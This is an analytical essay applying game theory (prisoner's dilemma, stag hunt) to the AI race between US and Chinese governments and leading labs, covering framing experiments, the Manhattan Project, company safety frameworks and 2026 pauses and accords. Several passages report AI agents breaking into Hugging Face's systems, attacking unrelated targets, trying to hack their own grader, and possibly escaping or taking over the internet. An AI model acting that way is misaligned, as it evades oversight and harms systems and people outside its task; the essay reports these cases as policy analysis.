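In her 2026 essay on AI as a Trojan horse race, Katja Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what their incentives reward. Chess champions could play chess aggressively in a hall where all the prizes were for checkers, but that wouldn't make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, developers can race even if racing is a bad way to get what they want.

Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city does not have enough reason to want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are hauling theirs in. Grace thinks the distinction between racing and having good reason to race matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination, on the grounds that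 their rivals will never stop. Both justifications depend on what the incentives are, which can't be inferred from the fact that people are racing.

Some readers objected that soldiers from a neighbour's horse would attack everyone else too. One suggested a version in which all the competitors are in the same city and haul horses into different districts. That version matches Papenhausen's basic model, in which a district does better to haul in a horse if its neighbour is already doing so.

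The objection shows that racing can be a sensible response when others race. But it also supports Grace's point about coordination, because districts that race for this reason would stop if they expected their neighbours to stop. She had already warned in Time that calling AI an arms race encourages researchers and investors to think they must pursue their own interests.

### What happens when a game gets a new name

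Psychologists and economists have tested whether a game's name can change how people play it. In 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported experiments in which American students and, separately, Israeli pilots played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The name affected players' choices much more than people asked to predict those choices had expected, while players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate. A government that sees a rival racing might similarly blame the rival's character when the cause is how the rival understands the situation.

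*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects the results of this experiment and later ones. The table shows those that compared "Community" with a name from business or finance:

| Other name | Year | Participants | Group size | Rounds | Extra cooperation under "Community" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wall Street** | 2004 | 48 | 2 | 7 | +34.6 points |
| **Stock Exchange** | 2009 | 93 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 points |
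| **Stock Market** | 2012 | 448 | 2 | 1 | +18.5 points |
| **Banker** | 2015 | 52 | 2 | 1 | −8.9 points |
| **Stock Exchange** | 2020 | 204 | 2 | 1 | +10.7 points |

The smallest experiment found the largest effect, about twice that found in the experiment with the most participants. When players in a group of four chose how much money to contribute, the game's name made almost no difference.

*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) also investigated why names matter. The name's effect disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own choice, and when the players moved in turn. These results suggest that the name "Community Game" changed what players expected of each other. If it had simply made people kinder, it should have worked in those versions too.

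Players who care only about money should defect in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever they expect the other player to do. But many participants probably preferred to cooperate with someone who cooperated, so for them it was an assurance game even though the monetary payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. When players move in turn, the first can demonstrate cooperation to the second, so the game's name affects their choices less. AI developers who can observe each other's restraint should therefore be less influenced by talk of a race.

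Beliefs may not be the whole explanation. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports an experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who contributed more under the name "Community" than under "Wall Street" when the game lasted ten rounds, but not when it lasted one. Both players' beliefs and their concern for others predicted their contributions, and concern for others seemed to matter most under "Community".

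A name can also have the opposite effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more in the "Wall Street" game, though the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs. These experiments are fairly good evidence that a word can shift expectations, but not that the word "race" always makes people less cooperative. Governments also have far more information about each other than anonymous players do.

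### The race against a German atomic bomb

People who want a race to AGI often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The German army started a uranium project that autumn, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable.

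Early in 1942, however, the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. That summer the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which grew to employ more than 100,000 people. Many of its scientists believed they were in a desperate race with Germany, but Germany had no comparable programme.

A mistaken belief about a rival helped to start the American atomic bomb programme, which continued after the belief was corrected. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. If fear of a German bomb had been the only reason for the programme, this news should have ended it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did leave, but the United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

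The secrecy around the American effort also revealed it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Because a rival can draw conclusions from silence, a government that wants to avoid provoking one has to be careful about what it does as well as what it says.

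The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out that superintelligence, unlike the atomic bomb, could endanger its own builders even if it worked as well as they had hoped. The bomb endangered its targets, and its designers soon ruled out the possibility that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Racing an imaginary rival cost the United States money in the 1940s, but a similar mistake about superintelligence could do far greater harm to everyone.

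### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. But in the passage Arbel and Tokson quote, winning means having the largest AI "ecosystem", which would let a country set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Two White House officials described the race mainly as a competition for customers. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as a harmful distraction.

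Other parts of the American government have wanted a race to AGI itself. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Transformer reports that officials in the Biden administration feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Yet the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race.

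Chinese plans focus more on using AI throughout the economy. Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative as the country's most comprehensive AI strategy and notes that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It prioritizes boosting growth and dealing with demographic problems by spreading AI through different industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led push for AGI would require.

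Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, likewise found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China still did not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but warned that it might feel compelled to if the race narrative took hold.

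Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese companies also release models only months behind the American leaders. A government that supports such companies could end up with AGI even if it never made AGI a national goal.

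The case that China isn't racing also relies heavily on one researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several of its main texts, Rendall and colleagues quote him, and the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him. The official documents support his reading, but they cannot rule out a secret programme.

### Which came first, the talk or the money?

In Washington, much of the talk of an AI race came before the government's spending on AI. Transformer traces American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The Pentagon's annual budget request for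 AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China, won large contracts.

This order of events fits the idea of a self-fulfilling race but does not prove it. American race talk was partly a response to a real Chinese plan. The Pentagon's requests were also tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies have been spending on data centres. The success of ChatGPT and competition among those companies could explain most of that spending, even without rivalry with China.

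New products can also provoke rivals more directly than speeches do. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's September 2024 model, which reasons at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later, and Sacks then argued that R1's success justified Trump's decision to scrap Biden's rules on AI. Each side was responding to something the other had built, and both would probably have done so whatever anyone called the competition.

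There is less evidence about how American talk of a race affects China. When the White House released its plan in July 2025, Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is what the theory would predict, but the evidence is one person's remark.

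### If the race is real

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the prize itself drives the race. It places the United States and China in Tan's "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. If this is right, changing how people describe AI development would not remove the danger, and a country that stopped talking about a race might fail to prepare for one.

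The argument requires the Chinese government to see AGI as a decisive prize, and its published plans give little sign of that. But a government that was secretly racing might publish the same plans, because it would want its rival to hold back. US officials should therefore be cautious about Chinese reassurances, as they should be about warnings from companies that want contracts.

How much caution is reasonable depends on how bad each mistake would be. With a 15% risk and L = −1, holding back while the rival races lowers the payoff by 0.85, and racing against a rival that would have held back lowers it by 0.50. If losing is as bad as extinction (L = −9), the first mistake lowers the payoff by 4.25 and the second still lowers it by 0.50. Two people who both think there is an 80% chance that China will hold back can therefore disagree about whether to race if they disagree about how bad losing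 is. Holding back is the better choice at L = −1, where it requires a 63% chance that China will do the same, but not at L = −9, where it requires 89%.

A country can also make itself less vulnerable without announcing a race, for example by protecting its models from theft and watching for large foreign data centres. If such measures raised S by 0.30, the confidence needed would fall from 63% to 52% in the first case. In the second it would still be about 89%, so a government that afraid of losing would need better evidence about China. Export controls might also help, but a rival is more likely to see them as an attempt to win.

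## What developers and governments have done after warning signs

A government that distrusts its rival's reassurances might hope that a frightening incident would convince both of them at once. But a warning sign may alarm only one side. Take W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9 again, so that restraint is self-enforcing from a risk of 10%. Two developers both start at 5%. A then sees a test result that raises its estimate to 20%, while B still says 5%:

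| | A (20%) | B (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −1.80 | −0.45 |
| **S** | −2.60 | −1.40 |
| **Game** | stag hunt | prisoner's dilemma |

B races whatever A does. A can predict this and races too, because −1.80 is better than −2.60. A behaves exactly as before, even though it now fears the race much more.

If A could persuade B, A's payoff would rise from −1.80 to 0, so A has a strong reason to share what it found. But B has reason to be suspicious, because A would want B to stop even if A meant to carry on. Racing alone (−1.00) is better for A than racing against B (−1.80). Evidence that B can check itself, or that comes from an outside investigator, is therefore more convincing than A's word.

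Even two alarmed developers may keep racing if neither knows that the other is alarmed. Suppose each has privately raised its risk estimate to 20% and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has too. Each needs to be 44% sure that the other will hold back, so both race, although both would rather stop. A public report on an incident can solve this, because each developer knows that the other has read it. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the report persuaded the other, both can hold back. But if the report raised their estimates only to 12%, each would need to be 81% sure, so 70% would not be enough.

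### Could an accident speed up the race?

David Tan doubts that even a shared warning would slow developers. Some people expect a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, a disaster short of extinction that frightens everyone into cooperating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives three examples of such a disaster: a trading agent that sets off a global financial crash, a model that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and terrorists who use a freely available model to make a new pathogen. In Tan's model, such an event raises D, which cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Tan concludes that a disaster would be decisive only if it led governments to change the payoffs, through liability or prize-sharing.

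A warning sign can also raise p, the probability of catastrophe. Tan's formulas can be applied again with a prize of 10, an investment cost of 1 and D = 100, as both states raise their estimates of p from 5% to 20%. The prize at which a state wants to go first rises only from 1.05 to 1.25, so Tan is right that a state still tries to beat a rival it is sure will deploy. But the payoff from deploying while the rival waits falls from 3.5 to −13, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An agreement to wait, which either state would have broken before the warning, becomes self-enforcing.

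Tan also argues that a warning shot will speed up the race if each side believes its own AI is safer. The effect of an accident then depends largely on whom people blame. Suppose A thinks the risk is 10% whichever side deploys, which makes leading worth 8 more than following. Then an accident happens at B's laboratory. If A concludes that B is careless and raises its estimate of B's risk to 25%, the advantage of leading rises to 23. If A concludes that the technology is more dangerous than anyone thought and raises both estimates to 25%, the advantage falls to 6.5.

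After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own. He described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

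The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it is a weak test of Tan's prediction about disasters and a better test of whether developers act on a warning they can ignore with almost no consequences for themselves.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that keeps racing after such a warning, while its rivals also race, shows only that it prefers P to S. To show that it is in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, it would have to race while its rivals held back. Developers have hardly ever been in that position, but the leading companies have written down what they would do in some such cases.

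Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Taken literally, this promises restraint even if every rival races, which makes sense only in a harmony game.

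An Anthropic insider writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. When Anthropic gave up its pledge in February 2026, it may have changed what it expected its rivals to do, but not how it ranked the outcomes.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reason to prefer P to S that has nothing to do with revenue, although the company would lose revenue as well. An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors:

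| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| **None will soon have a "highly capable" model** | to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| **All that have or will soon have one can make strong safety arguments** | to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| **One has a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford** | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

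In the first two cases, Anthropic would be giving up a chance to race while its rivals were behind or being careful. A company that preferred T to R would not want to keep those promises, so by making them Anthropic has claimed in writing that it has the payoffs of an assurance game.

The conditions are hard to meet, however. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors in the first case and strong evidence about all the relevant ones in the second, so one careless rival releases it from the second promise. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI tools do not meet the doubling test if they merely stop progress from slowing down. The company's board can also change the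 policy. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their commitments conditional as well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, since some precautions do little good unless everybody takes them.

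OpenAI's rule would prevent a ratchet like the one in "Racing to the Precipice" if every company followed it, because no company could be the first to lower its safeguards. If one company ignored the rule, the others could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level.

None of these clauses shows that a company wants to race while others hold back. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might write the same clauses, since it gives up nothing by promising to join in restraint if it never expects to have to keep the promise. Companies also have a legal reason to maintain their frameworks, which GovAI notes have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

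### What company heads say they would do

Demis Hassabis and Amodei had already said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if everyone joined it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that both also suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Both remarks fit an assurance game, but the one about regulators fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well.

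In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did. It did not commit to the limits, which Amodei said would need coordination and, in some forms, government support to be legal. Competition law is therefore another possible reason why companies that want to slow down together have not done so.

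Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. His argument concerns R, the value of mutual restraint, which is higher when developers can use the time to make the next model safer. R may therefore rise as models improve, even if the estimated risk stays the same.

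In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are so great. He describes something like an assurance game if restraint means a slower pace, but if it means that nobody builds, his payoffs could be those of a prisoner's dilemma or even a deadlock. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken at face value, this means he would hold back even alone if the risk were high enough.

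*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. It also notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown suits a leader because everyone keeps their place. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, a frontrunner may be willing to pause when a laggard is not. Approval from Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, is therefore slightly better evidence of a wish for mutual restraint than Amodei's own proposal, although they only expressed approval and did not have to give anything up.

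We can infer even less about which game the companies are in from their support for a law that binds everybody. A company in a prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual restraint (R) to mutual racing (P), so it should welcome a rule that makes its rivals hold back too. Its behavior would differ from that of a company in a stag hunt only once the rule was in force and it had a chance to cheat.

### After the escapes

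OpenAI paused one unreleased model in July. In an August 26 report on the Hugging Face break-in, it admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same article describes a letter about cyber defence whose signatories took it as given that companies would keep building more capable models, and treated this as something to prepare for. They predicted that attacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the months ahead as a result.

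A week later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It would still release the model broadly, but at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). OpenAI gave up some possible sales by limiting access this way. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and Axios describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. A company with no interest in mutual restraint could have made the same decision to win over both groups.

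On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it contains no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies in a deadlock, where all prefer racing to holding back, could readily have signed this accord. Its audits may still matter later, because rivals that can check each other's safety work need less trust to reach further agreements.

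Anthropic went furthest. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him describing two earlier, separate delays: Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

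Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Reassigning more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, is much harder to fake than announcing a delay, which a company might have needed anyway, for example because its computers were not ready.

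Here a leading developer accepted a small version of S, holding back while its rivals were free to go on. It is hard to tell how much it gave up. The lead in AI changes hands so often that a company could easily lose first place in six weeks. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do much harm, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend.

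Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Voters had just shown their dislike of AI in the midterm elections. In February, a Pew poll cited in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* had found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and at other times is constrained in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

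It is also unclear whether the delay was a response to a warning sign. Nolan reports that Amodei called it proactive and said that no safety or security incident had triggered it. However, he had given the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down in September. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors.

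The best evidence of how Anthropic ranks the outcomes is the difference between what it does alone and what it asks of everybody. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait by itself. It seems willing to wait two weeks while its rivals race, but not two or three months. This fits an assurance game in which S, the payoff for holding back while rivals race, falls as the delay gets longer. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma over longer delays, because a company that would cheat on a 60-day rule would still like its rivals to follow one.

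Johnson interprets the pause partly as an attempt to get other leading companies to call for a larger halt. If a rival matched the delay and Anthropic then extended it, that would be the first real evidence that Anthropic prefers mutual restraint (R) to pulling ahead while a rival holds back (T). If Anthropic instead used the rival's delay to pull ahead, that would be evidence that it prefers T.

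### Keeping dangerous knowledge back

Developers sometimes limit only one dangerous ability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot did this without any promise from its rivals, although a lower score is a visible disadvantage in an industry that competes on tests.

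Moonshot probably lost little business through this restraint, because few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers. It may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators at home and abroad, especially as nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it. The new model was less dangerous than it could have been but still much more capable of attacks than the previous one (81% against 33%), so Moonshot was still racing, though with some restraint.

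On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

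Keeping these methods secret should be much easier than slowing down. Suppose that publishing first brings a company prestige worth 1, which the two companies would share if both published, and that each loses 5 if either publishes, because criminals could attack its systems. A company then gets −4 if it alone publishes (T), 0 if neither does (R), −4.5 if both do (P) and −5 if only the other does (S). This is a stag hunt, but a company needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will keep quiet for its own silence to be the better choice. Both companies' systems depend on the weakened cryptography until they finish replacing it, so neither could gain by exposing the other before then. They plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

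Other explanations fit equally well. A company that published an attack on codes protecting government networks could expect severe trouble from the government, whatever its rival did. Publicity also mattered. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, and that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people. The episode does show that two fierce competitors can agree on a common position when the government brings them together and neither loses much by agreeing.

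Anthropic and OpenAI did not agree to do less research. They endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and noted that not all laboratories are American. They also argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good argument about cryptography, where defenders can switch to standards without the same weakness. It does not apply to building superintelligence, because discovering how to build a dangerous AI does not give everyone else a defence against it.

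Secrecy also has limits. Once the two companies announced that the weaknesses existed, every other laboratory knew there was something to find, just as Soviet physicists learned something in 1942 from the absence of fission papers in American journals. The announcement was still necessary, because people will not replace their cryptography without a reason.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have promised each other less than the companies have. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in September 2026, Axios reported that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House listed these steps in a fact sheet. Amodei welcomed them but wanted the United States to keep its export controls.

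The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

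So the two governments wrote down a way to exchange information and a general principle, but set no limits on training, computing power or deployment that either could break. What they wrote is consistent with every game considered here. Two states in a stag hunt might start a dialogue to build trust. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma might do the same because each would like the other to slow down, and a dialogue doesn't require either to do so. Even states in a deadlock would want to avoid a war started by a misunderstood accident. Both leaders could also use a friendly summit to please audiences at home and abroad.

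The difference between the American and Chinese accounts also matters because an agreement can reassure each side only if both know what they have agreed to. If China never accepted the rule that Bessent described, American officials may later mistake ordinary Chinese conduct for cheating.

Bessent had said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. The talks did not test this, since neither country publicly offered to slow down if the other did. Either government could make a limited offer, such as a proposal that both delay training models above a certain size for six weeks, as Anthropic has delayed its own, and let each other watch their largest data centres. A refusal would be some evidence that the other government wanted to race, though it could also refuse because it feared what inspectors would learn.

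The incident channel could still be useful when only one side has seen a warning. If an American company's agents escaped and nearly caused a disaster, Washington could tell Beijing about it before rumours spread, and Beijing would know that Washington was alarmed too. But the report would persuade Beijing only if it contained evidence that Chinese experts could check. Otherwise, Chinese officials might suspect that the United States was exaggerating the danger to slow them down.
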